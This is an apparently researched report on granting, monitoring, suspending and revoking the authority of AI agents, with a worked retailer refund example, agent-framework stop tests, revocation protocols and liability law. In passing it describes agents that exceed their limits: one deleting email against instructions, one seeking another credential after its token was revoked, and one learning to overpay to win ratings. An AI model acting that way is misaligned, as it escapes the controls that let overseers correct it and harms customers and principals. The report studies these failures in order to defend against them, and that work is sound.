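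Shajari's system links each part of an agent's authority to the evidence that supports it. When a change affects some of that evidence, the system re-evaluates only the parts that depend on it. Each approved action also carries the version number of the authority behind it. If the agent's limit falls while a payment is waiting in a queue, the payment system can reject the payment as out of date. In simulated trading, a prototype narrowed and restored an agent's authority as intended and stopped outdated orders. Nobody has yet tested the system in other kinds of work. The system also depends on someone recording the right assumptions. If Yue had recorded that her tests covered only small inboxes, such a system could have restricted the agent when she connected the large one. But she probably wouldn't have thought to record that unless she had foreseen the problem.

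### Earning authority and limiting what an agent learns

Principals often want to give an agent more freedom as it proves itself. Zhang and Zhang would allow this only below a ceiling that the agent's performance cannot raise:

Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

The agent's authority at time t, Pₜ, is the intersection of B, the largest set of effects the principal allows, and Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ, the authority proposed at that time. The retailer could set a ceiling of $200 per refund and start the agent at $50. The agent's limit could fall at any time, but it could rise only on evidence that the grant specifies, and only a new grant could raise it above $200.

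Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can produce effects beyond the principal's ceiling if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every consequential action and correctly judges the most that action could do. The proof also requires that no sub-agent receive authority beyond that ceiling. They have not yet measured how often agents outgrow the authority they were granted or how much interruption their scheme would cause.

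If high customer ratings earned more authority, the agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation could have qualified by making refunds it should have refused. An employee's check of randomly chosen refunds would be better evidence. Zhang and Zhang point out that when an agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, only the ceiling on its authority gives any security. The retailer should therefore choose a ceiling it could tolerate from the first day.

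A principal can also limit what the agent may learn. Ferreira proposes that a long-running assistant should adapt to its principal only within authorised bounds. The refund agent might be allowed to remember which language a customer prefers, but not to form its own views on who deserves a refund. This could prevent the habit in Shao's simulation, but it can be hard to enforce because memories are often ordinary sentences. "Customers who complain twice appreciate a quick settlement" looks like a note about service but could work as a rule about refunds. Ferreira did not test the proposal experimentally. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references instead of rules, which reduced harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%, so an instruction alone is not enough.

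### Checking whether the principal can still direct the agent

All these safeguards assume that there is someone to approve a renewal. Bucci and colleagues propose that systems also check the "subject agency state", meaning whether the person behind a grant can still direct, confirm or withdraw it when the agent acts. They describe five states:

| State of the principal | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
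| Normal | Follow current instructions |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue under earlier instructions |
| Impaired | Only what the principal authorised in advance for this state; new instructions wait |
| Unresponsive | Act under a person the principal named beforehand |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under a legal arrangement such as a power of attorney, following the principal's earlier wishes |

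This check can catch a problem that tests of the agent would miss. Suppose an elderly man has an agent that pays his bills, and he develops dementia. The agent may work perfectly and still carry out instructions he no longer understands.

But somebody has to decide which state he is in, and Bucci and colleagues leave open who that should be. They would have software infer the state from signs such as how quickly and regularly a person responds. A mistake could lock a competent person out of their own agent because they were on holiday or had changed their routine. The draft mentions working implementations of this, but anyone relying on one would need to know how often it is wrong.

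A company such as the retailer can use a simpler version by linking each grant to its staff records, so authority passes to the deputy when the owner leaves. Neither version would catch an owner who answers every message but has stopped looking at refunds. To test for that, the retailer could ask the owner at each renewal to explain five of last week's refunds.

### A refund agent that becomes more generous

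Suppose the developer updates the refund agent's model on day 20 of the grant without changing its name. The retailer's policy allows a partial refund for minor damage, but the agent now tends to refund the full price. The average refund rises from $40 to $46 and the daily total from $48,000 to $55,200. The payment system blocks nothing, because each refund is below $200 and the total is below $60,000. The safeguards would work as follows:

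| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Expiry after 90 days | A review on day 90, after $504,000 in extra refunds |
| Expiry after 30 days | A review on day 30, after $72,000 |
| Re-approval for a new model version | No review unless the developer announces the update |
| Weekly test on old cases | A warning within seven days, after at most $50,400 |
| More authority for high ratings | Probably a higher limit, because customers are pleased |
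| Limits on learning | No effect, because the change came from the model |
| Check on the owner | No effect, because the manager is at work |

The weekly test is the most useful here. The retailer could run the agent on 500 old cases that experienced staff have settled and record whether it pays in full, pays in part, refuses or refers each one to a person. If 40 outcomes differ from the previous week's, D is 8%. Running the same version twice would show how much of that is chance. If two such runs usually differ by 1%, and 36 of the 40 cases changed from a partial refund to a full one, the agent has become more generous. The retailer should compare the amounts too, because *RADE* notes that D misses changes within the same type of outcome, such as a partial refund that rises from $20 to $35.

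The test should use a copy of the agent's current memory, and some of the cases should come late in a long session. A fresh copy would have neither the habits the agent has learned nor a summary that has dropped a rule. Yue's small inbox had the same limitation.

The manager can send claims for minor damage to staff until the new version passes. *Recursive Governance* would require suspending the agent, which would leave 1,200 customers a day waiting. That seems excessive when the average overpayment is $6, but it would be right if the agent had started sending out customers' addresses. If the retailer decides that it likes the more generous refunds, it should change its policy and issue a new grant, so that the change is its own decision rather than a side effect of the update.

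### Who is responsible for what an agent learns

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody chose the new behaviour, even indirectly through an update. Suppose the refund agent learns to overpay because customers then give it higher ratings. The developer did not train it to overpay, and the retailer's policy forbids it. This resembles Matthias's elevator, whose manufacturer could say that the machine had changed its own settings.

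However, people chose the process that produced the habit. The developer built a memory that stores ratings beside past actions. The retailer switched it on, used ratings as the measure of success and perhaps never checked whether the refunds were correct. Shao and colleagues have also described the risk of over-refunding, so neither company can now call it unforeseeable.

Under Ferreira's rule, the retailer answers for the agent because it holds the mandate, even if a supplier runs the software and can shut it down. Blame should depend more on who could see and correct what the agent learned. If the retailer could read and erase the agent's memory but left the habit in place for three months, the retailer deserves most of the blame. If the developer hid the memory or gave customers no way to switch learning off, the developer deserves more of it. If the retailer's weekly test caught the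 habit three days after it appeared, nobody has done much wrong, though the retailer still bears the cost.

Yue was the principal, the deployer and the user. She called the incident a "rookie mistake", and she could have withheld permission to delete until she had seen the suggestions. But she had given a clear instruction and tested the agent for weeks. The software was also at fault, because its design let a summary discard the instruction.

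### Whether renewal brings the supervision back

If the renewal triggers are badly chosen, a retailer would have to renew the agent's authority so often that it may as well employ clerks. For example, an agent that saves a memory after every case would need 1,200 renewals a day if its grant were tied to its exact state.

Well-chosen triggers require much less work than approving every refund, which would take 1,800 hours over 90 days at one minute each. Suppose the weekly tests reveal three changes in that period, and each change requires reading 40 cases at three minutes a case. That takes 6 hours, and a full review at the end might take another 8. Checking a random sample for two hours a day adds 180 hours. The total is 194 hours, or about 11% of the time needed to approve every refund. Nearly all of it goes to the daily sample, which the retailer would need even if the agent never changed.

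Shajari's approach could reduce the work further, since a change that does not affect the agent's authority needs no new approval. In the trading tests, the prototype correctly left authority in place after irrelevant changes. But the tests did not measure how much work the system would create for staff, and Zhang and Zhang say that unnecessary suspensions and repeated requests for approval still need to be measured. An owner who gets a false alarm every week may also start renewing the grant out of habit, just as reviewers come to approve code.

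The objection is stronger for individuals. Someone who wants help with email will not write 500 test cases, so the product has to protect them. It could keep the user's rules outside the summary, hold deletions until the user confirms them, and end the agent's access after a week without use.

Some agents may change so fast that last week's test is a poor guide to this week's behaviour. Renewing their authority often enough could then take as much work as approving each action. A principal should give such an agent authority for one task at a time, or limit it to actions that someone can undo.

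## Suspending and revoking authority while an agent is running

Suppose that at 6 p.m., after an update to the returns database, the refund agent starts reading "return label printed" as "goods received" and paying customers who have sent nothing back. One refund in ten is now wrong, at $80 each. The limits in the grant do not catch this because each payment is below $200 and the daily total rises from $48,000 to at most $57,600, which is under the $60,000 cap. The grant still has weeks to run, so someone has to notice the fault and stop the agent while it is running.

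"Stopping" an agent can mean three things. Cancelling sends a request for a task to stop. Suspending pauses the agent's authority so that it can resume later. Revoking ends that authority, so the agent can take no further action under it. A manager who clicks "cancel" on a dashboard may believe they have revoked the agent's authority when they have only requested that the task stop.

### The order of a stop

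1. **Detect.** A person or a program notices that refunds are going wrong.
2. **Decide.** Someone with the power to do so chooses to stop all or part of the agent's work.
3. **Block new actions.** The payment system and the mail server start refusing the agent's requests.
4. **Withdraw credentials.** The issuer cancels the agent's tokens, along with any that the agent passed to others, and issues no more.
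5. **Deal with work already queued or passed on.** Staff find the waiting payments, scheduled emails and tasks that other agents have accepted, and decide whether each should finish.
6. **Confirm.** Someone checks with each service that nothing more can happen under the old authority.

The retailer should block the agent before withdrawing its credentials, because a refusal by the payment system takes effect at once, while a token may keep working after its issuer cancels it. An agent whose credential suddenly fails may also look for another, as the PocketOS agent did. The retailer should also block the agent before shutting down its program, because the program may hold the only list of the work it has handed to others.

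The fifth step takes judgement because stopping the agent at the wrong moment can also do damage. Suppose the agent refunds a customer for a broken lamp and is about to cancel the replacement. If it is stopped between the two actions, someone has to cancel the replacement by hand, or the customer will get both the refund and a new lamp.

### Why cancelling, ending the process and revoking a token each fall short

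Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that each of these blocks one way of acting but leaves others open.

Cancelling a task depends on the cooperation of whatever is running it. Under the agent protocols MCP and A2A, a service that receives a cancellation tries to stop the task, but its acknowledgement does not prove that the underlying work has stopped. A refund that has already reached the payment provider can go through after the agent reports that it has been cancelled. Summer Yue's messages telling her email agent to stop also depended on the agent's cooperation.

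Ending the process shuts down the program on one computer, but it does not cancel a message in a queue, a timer set for midnight, or a task that another company's agent has accepted. Yue could run to the machine that hosted her agent, but the retailer has no such access to its payment provider's computers.

Revoking a token cancels one credential at the service that issued it. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry date, without checking with the issuer, so they continue to accept a revoked token until it expires. Tokens derived from the revoked one may also remain valid. A payment provider that has already accepted a job may pay without checking the token again. In the blockchain scheme of Ramil and colleagues, a withdrawal of authority takes effect only when the ledger finalises it, so a trade finalised first is still valid even if the owner had already sent the withdrawal.

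Doing all three may not stop the work either. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an operator receives a successful cancellation, revokes the token and sees the process exit. These observations are all accurate, but a queue has already accepted a message, which a remote worker then uses to turn an earlier reservation into a completed action.

### What six agent frameworks do when told to stop

Developers build many agents with frameworks, which are toolkits that run the model, call its tools and provide functions for approval, cancellation and timeouts. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these functions in six widely used frameworks. A user would reasonably expect that consequential actions wait while a run is paused for approval, a rejected action never happens, resuming a run does not repeat finished work, and nothing more takes effect after a cancellation or timeout. None of the six frameworks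 met all these expectations.

The tests used tiny workflows with no language model, so any failure came from the framework. Each action wrote a line to a log when it would have taken effect, so Khan could see whether the action came before or after the stop.

For example, suppose the refund agent decides in one step to pay a $180 refund, which needs approval, and to email the customer that the money is on its way.

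- **Approval.** The refund waits, but the email goes out while the manager is still reading the case. If the manager refuses the refund, the customer has already received the promise.
- **Resuming.** Suppose the agent sends the email first and then asks for approval. Once the manager approves, some frameworks run the whole step again from the beginning, and the customer gets two emails.
- **Cancellation.** The manager cancels while the agent is waiting for a slow payment system. The screen shows that the run has ended, and the payment goes through a few seconds later.
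- **Timeout.** The framework gives up on a payment after 30 seconds and reports a failure, but the payment completes after 40. An agent that tries again may pay twice.

| Framework | Approval | Resuming | Cancellation | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails |
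| OpenAI Agents SDK | Fails | Works | Fails | Works, or refuses the set-up |
| CrewAI | No approval before an action | No result | Fails | Reports late, after the action has taken effect |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The approval failure therefore appeared in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action. CrewAI only asks for a person's feedback afterwards.

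In the five Python frameworks, "fails" under cancellation means that a tool running on a separate thread finished its work after the cancellation. Three of them stopped cleanly when the tool was written so that the framework could interrupt it. The person pressing the button cannot tell which kind of tool is running. OpenAI's toolkit will not attach its built-in time limit to a tool it cannot interrupt, which is better than offering a limit that does not work. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline from the surrounding program.

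A manager cannot avoid the approval failure by answering quickly. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions placed in later steps or after the approval did. A developer can therefore avoid the problem on LangGraph by giving the approval its own step, though the workflow will run somewhat slower.

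How often this matters depends on whether the model requests several actions at once. In ten tasks that Khan wrote, GPT-4o combined an action needing approval with a harmless lookup in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. On the three tasks most likely to cause trouble, an action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 live runs with four models. GPT-4o and Claude were much less likely to combine an action with a lookup on customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, where none of their 71 batches of consequential actions included a harmless lookup. However, 9 of GPT-4o's 52 batches included two consequential actions, and when a task plainly called for two, such as releasing software and notifying people, GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs.

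Refunding a customer and emailing them is a task of that kind, so the retailer should not rely on the model to do one thing at a time. GPT-4o is well behind today's leading models, and the rates may have changed. The failures in the table do not depend on the model, although later versions of the frameworks may fix them.

Khan also found 13 public reports of related problems. Several describe repeated work or cancelled tasks that kept running, but none describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Such actions may be rare, or people may not notice them.

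### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair is SoundGate, a small separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. Each request names the run, gives the action a stable identifier such as "refund, order 5512", and states whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
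3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The gate checks for cancellation first so that a late request from a cancelled run cannot get through. The agent can keep reading records and preparing other cases while the gate holds an action. When Khan routed the consequential actions in the 1,200 live runs through the gate, none took effect during a pause. The check added about a millisecond to each action.

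In the refund example, the gate would still release the email unless the retailer had marked it as needing approval. Someone has to work out which actions belong together, and a promise to pay should wait for the same decision as the payment.

The repair works only if every effect passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect the email tool, emails go out even when the gate would have blocked them. To prevent this, Khan also used the operating system to stop tools from reaching anything on the network except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error that somebody will probably notice, instead of running unobserved. Tools that change files or pass data to other programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

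Even a complete gate cannot recall a payment it has released or improve a manager's decisions. Like the payment system, it detects a repeated request only if the agent uses the same identifier. If the gate breaks down, the agent's tools must block its actions. That is reasonable for payments, but it means the retailer has another program to keep running.

Khan compared the gate with Temporal, a system that runs long jobs and records each completed step. Temporal prevented repeated work after an approval, but an action running in parallel with the approval still went ahead, and late actions could still follow a cancellation or a timeout. Pausing parallel work is not a documented feature of Temporal, so the first of these problems is a limitation rather than a bug. It suggests that a retailer would need a gate even with a more robust system underneath.

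The gate is simple enough to check thoroughly, and Khan did so with mathematical proofs and millions of test operations. These checks uncovered two faults in earlier versions, one of which could have released the same action twice. However, all the evidence comes from the gate's developer, and an outside team might connect the gate to real tools less carefully.

### Confirming that the authority has ended

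A gate can block a cancelled run's requests, but the refund agent may already have passed work to a translation service, a payment provider and an email company. The retailer needs to know whether any of them can still act on the agent's old authority, and Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for checking this.

The protocol starts by retiring one source of authority, in this case the customer-service manager's current grant. A central ledger records the retirement, after which nobody can issue or pass on new authority under that grant. Work already under way can still go through, because the ledger does not control the payment provider.

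Every service that can act on the grant must therefore install a fence, a rule that rejects any later action relying on the grant. The payment provider cannot install its fence at exactly the moment the ledger retires the grant. If it accepts a refund after the grant is retired but before the fence is in place, it must issue a receipt so that the retailer knows about the payment.

Messages in transit need separate treatment. The refund agent's system may report that it has nothing left to send, and the email company may report that it has received nothing. Both can be right at the moment they check while a message is travelling between them. The protocol gives every message a unique identifier and requires

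S = T = R

where T is the set of messages recorded under the old grant when the ledger retired it, S is the set that the senders report, and R is the set for which there is a final answer, such as accepted, rejected or expired. Matching identifiers is safer than matching totals, because one missing message and one unexpected message would leave the total unchanged.

The retailer should not stop work that someone else has properly authorised. Suppose the translation service also works for the warranty team. Let A be the refund manager's authority and B the warranty manager's. If either is sufficient for a job, the protocol records the job's support as {{A}, {B}}. When the retailer retires A, the job can continue only after the system has checked that B is still valid and formally moved the job to B. Without the formal move, an agent could keep using A just by changing the name on the job.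 If the job needs both managers' authority, its support is {{A, B}}, and it must stop when A is retired.

At the end, the protocol gives one of three answers:

- **Stopped.** Every listed service has a fence, and the records account for all the relevant work and messages.
- **Not stopped.** There is evidence of something that can still act under the old grant, or that has acted after a fence.
- **Cannot tell.** Some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

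Waiting longer does not justify changing a status from "cannot tell" to "stopped". Even when the status is "stopped", other work may be continuing under other grants, and refunds that went through before the fence remain paid.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version in 17 cases.

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acknowledges cancellation, nothing else done | 2 | False stop: a late action goes through |
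| Grant retired, no fence | 1 | Not stopped: a late action goes through |
| Grant retired and fence installed | 2 | Stopped: the late action is rejected |
| System restarts, or an old process acts on outdated information | 2 | Stopped: the late action is rejected |
| Another valid grant supports the work | 1 | Stopped, and the work continues under the other grant |
| A service reveals too little, or a fence is missing | 2 | Cannot tell |
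| Actions accepted before the fence | 1 | Stopped, with a receipt for each of two actions |
| Work still open, or a message still in transit | 2 | Not stopped |
| Repeated or conflicting requests for a certificate | 1 | Same certificate for an exact repeat; conflicting requests rejected |
| Work needs two grants but presents one | 1 | Rejected |
| Evidence mentions an unregistered message | 1 | Rejected |
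| Attempt to reopen a finished message | 1 | Rejected |

The first three rows of the table are the most useful because in each, the same kind of action was already scheduled. Neither cancelling the task nor retiring the grant prevented the action. It failed only when the service that would carry it out had a fence.

All 17 outcomes matched what the designers had specified. A separately written checker confirmed them and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered. This is good evidence that the program follows its design. But every test ran locally without outside services, using harmless records in place of payments and emails. The tests therefore do not show that a real payment provider would install a fence or issue the receipts.

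The largest obstacle may be services that offer no way to check their work, block it or make it expire. For these, the protocol can only return "cannot tell". A retailer that tried this with its present suppliers would probably get that result often, but it would still be useful because it would identify the supplier that somebody needs to phone. The protocol also relies on a complete list of services and credentials, and a token in a forgotten file, like the one the PocketOS agent found, would not be on it.

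### What a slow stop costs

At 50 cases an hour, the fault that began at 6 p.m. produces five wrong refunds an hour and costs $400 an hour. Nobody notices until 8 a.m., 14 hours later. The manager takes an hour to decide, and then asks the issuer to revoke the agent's token. The payment system goes on accepting that token for another hour, until it expires. By then, 20 more cases are in a queue that another program processes with its own credential. One in ten of those is also wrong. The total loss is

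$400 × (14 + 1 + 1) + 20 × 0.10 × $80 = $6,560

The retailer could reduce this in several ways.

| Change | Saving | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the queue | $160 | $6,400 |
| Use tokens that last five minutes | About $367 | About $6,193 |
| Block payments as soon as the manager decides | $400 | $6,160 |
| Detect the fault within an hour | $5,200 | $1,360 |

Short-lived tokens, which are often recommended for security, help, but they make the agent dependent on the issuer. The agent needs a new token 288 times a day instead of 24, and a short outage at the issuer would stop it. For this fault, earlier detection is worth about 14 times as much as shorter token lifetimes. Software that compared each hour's payments with the warehouse's record of goods received would probably catch the fault before 8 p.m.

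The priorities change when an agent loses money faster. If a fault cost $10,000 an hour and an alarm went off within a minute, most of the loss would come from the agent's token staying valid for an extra hour.

### False alarms

Suppose the retailer spreads its daily sample of 120 refunds evenly over 24 hours, so that staff check five an hour and review the results in batches of 20. Normally 1% of refunds are wrong. If a single wrong refund in a batch triggers an alarm, the retailer has an 88% chance of catching a fault that raises the error rate to 10% in the first full batch after it starts. But 18% of normal batches will also trigger the alarm, or about one false alarm a day. If the alarm requires two wrong refunds, false alarms fall to about one every ten days, but the chance of catching the fault in that first batch drops to 61%.

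The retailer's response to an alarm matters as much as the threshold that triggers it. Suppose an investigation takes an hour, and suspending the agent meanwhile delays 50 customers at a cost of $2 each in lost goodwill. The suspension costs $100 and prevents $400 in losses if the fault is real, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above 25%. If the agent can keep answering questions while the payment system holds only the refunds, the cost might fall to $25, and a 7% chance would be enough.

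The main advantage of suspending before revoking is that a mistaken suspension causes only an hour's delay. After a mistaken revocation, the retailer has to issue new credentials, restart tasks and perhaps work out which customers the agent had already paid. It can therefore suspend the agent's authority on suspicion and revoke it once it knows that the fault is real.

### Who may order a stop

More people should be able to suspend an agent than to restart it. The owner and deputy need full power over it, but the first person to see a problem may be a night-shift employee or someone in the finance department. The retailer could let any employee like these hold refunds for an hour. The owner or deputy would then have to extend the hold or end it, so that an anxious employee could not close the service for a week. Software could apply the same one-hour hold when a clear condition is met, such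 as two payments for one order.

People should be able to suspend or revoke an agent's authority without its cooperation. A stop that requires the agent's agreement is only a cancellation request, though the agent can still usefully report that something seems wrong.

Suspending an agent is harder when other teams depend on it. If the warranty and delivery teams wait for the refund agent to close cases before they act, suspending it will hold up their customers too. Their managers may press for a restart before anyone has found the fault. When it grants the authority, the retailer should list these dependencies and decide how each team will manage without the agent.

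Stopping the agent from issuing refunds on its own doesn't always have to halt the service. The agent could prepare each refund for an employee to approve. At 50 cases an hour and a minute each, one person could just about keep up. That would be exhausting over a whole day, but it would give the retailer time to investigate without leaving every customer waiting.

### Knight Capital and kill functions in trading

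Financial markets dealt with fast, unsupervised software long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. On the eighth, customers' orders activated an old function that could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. The system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, it had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

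Knight's staff made the problem worse when they first tried to fix it while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Blocking all outgoing orders would have limited the loss even if nobody understood the cause. At Knight's rate of loss, a token that stayed valid for five more minutes would have cost about $50 million.

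Knight's software followed fixed instructions, without a modern agent's discretion. But Knight's staff faced the same problem as the retailer's manager, who has to stop the payments before anyone knows why they are wrong.

Since 2018, European Union rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, and generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. In the United States, a rule that already applied to Knight requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed set financial limits or appear to be mistakes. The Securities and Exchange Commission found Knight's controls inadequate and fined the firm $12 million.

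Kill functions are easier to build for trading than for office agents. An unexecuted order sits at a known exchange, which has a standard way to cancel it. The refund agent's unfinished work may be spread across a payment queue, a mail server and another company's agent, each with its own cancellation procedure or none at all. Even in trading, a kill function does not reverse completed trades.

### Legal duties to stop or suspend

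The EU's AI Act sets a more general duty for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must let them monitor it, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. They must also be able to recognise the tendency to rely too much on its output.

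In the version of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 20 requires a provider whose system breaks the Act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

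These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them, partly because technical standards and national supervision were running late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the postponement covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include the deployers' duties.

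The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that rejects job applicants would be on the list. For such an agent, a button that only sends a cancellation request would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, since rejection letters could still go out after the screen showed that the agent had stopped. The article does not mention queued work or credentials, and it does not define a "safe state" for each system. If a recruitment agent stops after rejecting half the applicants, for example, the employer still has to decide what to tell the other half.

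## Assigning responsibility and liability after a failure

Once the retailer has stopped its agent, it has to find out what happened and who should pay for the damage. Suppose a customer tells the retailer that she has moved and that her former husband must not learn her new address. He shops at the same store and has the same surname. Three weeks later, both have open refund cases. The agent confuses them and emails him her order history, which includes the address. She has to move again, which costs $9,000.

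None of the retailer's controls blocked the email. The database let the agent open both records because both customers had open cases, and the mail server accepted the message because it was going to the address on the husband's order. This was a delegation failure, since the agent had permission to send the email but no mandate to tell one customer where another lives.

### Reconstructing what happened

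An investigation has to answer four questions, and the answers come from different records.

| Question | Where to look | What the retailer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted what? | The signed grant, its version number, the credential | The customer-service manager gave the agent access to every open case |
| What was the agent told? | Instructions, emails it read, summaries of earlier work | The customer's request was in an old email, but a later summary left it out |
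| What did it do? | Logs from the database and the mail server | It opened her record at 14:02 and sent the email at 14:03 |
| Who could have stopped it? | Test results, alerts, the list of people with power to stop it | Nobody saw the email first, but a test two months earlier had mixed up customers in 4 of 300 cases |

The last row matters most for blame, because the test result shows what the retailer knew before the harm. The retailer should copy the logs, the agent's memory and its instructions before repairing anything, and note which model version was running. The retailer should not rely on the agent's explanation without checking it.

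If the model is still available, an investigator can replay the case to find out what caused the error. Suppose the agent sends the wrong history in 12 of 200 replays with the incomplete summary, and in 3 of 200 when someone puts the customer's request back. The chance that the omission caused the error is then roughly

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.06 − 0.015) / 0.06 = 75%

where p₁ is the error rate without the request and p₀ the rate with it. Civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not, so 75% would be useful evidence. It assumes that restoring the request never causes an error that would not otherwise have happened, and with only 15 errors in all, the true figure could be well above or below 75%.

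Long chains of sub-delegation are much harder to reconstruct. Anita Srinivasan (2026) wants policymakers to require systems that make agents traceable, rather than wait until harm forces courts to improvise. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* recommends trace codes, which would help track failures that affect many systems at once.

A good reason to make such records compulsory is that retailers expecting lawsuits may otherwise keep few of them, since their logs are the customer's best evidence against them. Courts can often draw conclusions against a party that destroys evidence, but that helps the customer less when the retailer never collected any.

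### What each legal route requires

The customer cannot sue the agent. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that most legal systems impose liability only on legal persons, such as people and companies. She has to connect the email to the retailer or the developer, and there are four main ways to do it.

| Route | What she must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
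| Agency law | The agent acted with authority that the retailer gave it or appeared to give it | The agent is not a person, and the rules mainly concern promises and contracts |
| Negligence | The defendant owed her care, failed to take it, and so caused a foreseeable loss | The evidence of carelessness is inside the company |
| Employer-style liability | The conduct would have been wrongful in an employee doing the same work | A court would have to extend a rule about people to software |
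| Product liability | The product was defective and caused a type of damage that the law covers | The law often excludes lost money and privacy |

Agency law is most useful when an AI agent has promised something. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent cannot be a legal agent. But a company can still be bound by what its software agrees to. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If a retailer's AI agent promises a customer free replacements for life, the promise might therefore bind the retailer, unless the customer should have realised that it was a mistake.

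No one promised anything to the customer whose address leaked, so these rules help her little. They also help the retailer less than usual because the AI refund agent owns nothing, whereas an employer can, at least in theory, recover money from a disloyal human agent.

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* favours agency law, updated case by case, because nobody could foresee enough to design a complete framework from scratch. That is a fair objection to designing one, but people harmed in the early cases must pay lawyers to find out what the rule is.

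**Negligence** is a more promising claim for her. The retailer had to foresee only that the agent might send one customer's details to another, not this particular email, and its own test had shown that risk. A court would then ask what a reasonable retailer would have done, such as removing addresses from order histories. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, expects negligence to become a common basis for claims because it is flexible, and suggests that courts may examine how carefully a company chose its AI supplier. It also expects claims that suppliers failed to warn deployers about foreseeable risks.

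She would find it harder to prove that the developer was negligent. A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, notes that agents' unpredictability makes it difficult to show that anyone could have prevented a harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes cases where the user did not fully choose the harmful course and the developer did not specifically foresee it. It proposes separating cases where a person uses the agent purely as a tool, plans with it, or sees it drift from the task by itself. Ordinary rules on defects and warnings would still cover pure tool use. The misdirected email looks most like drift, since nobody planned any part of it.

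**Employer-style liability**, which lawyers call vicarious liability, would not require her to prove that the retailer was careless. An employer generally pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes even when it had forbidden the act. If a clerk had sent the email, the clerk would probably have been negligent, and the retailer would have been liable no matter how well it had trained the clerk.

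Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI because it requires a wrong by the employee, and software cannot legally commit one. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the same conduct would have been wrongful in a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, describe the argument that this approach would prevent companies from escaping liability by replacing employees with AI. They also use a Pennsylvania case to show how much vicarious liability can matter. A jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the 60% threshold above which a defendant in that state could have to pay other defendants' shares too.

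**Product liability** mainly concerns the developer. The claimant must show a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, but under strict liability does not have to show that the maker was careless. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and they often reject product claims for purely financial loss. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

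### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known early case involves a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. It also linked to another page on the site, which said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

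Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and called the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

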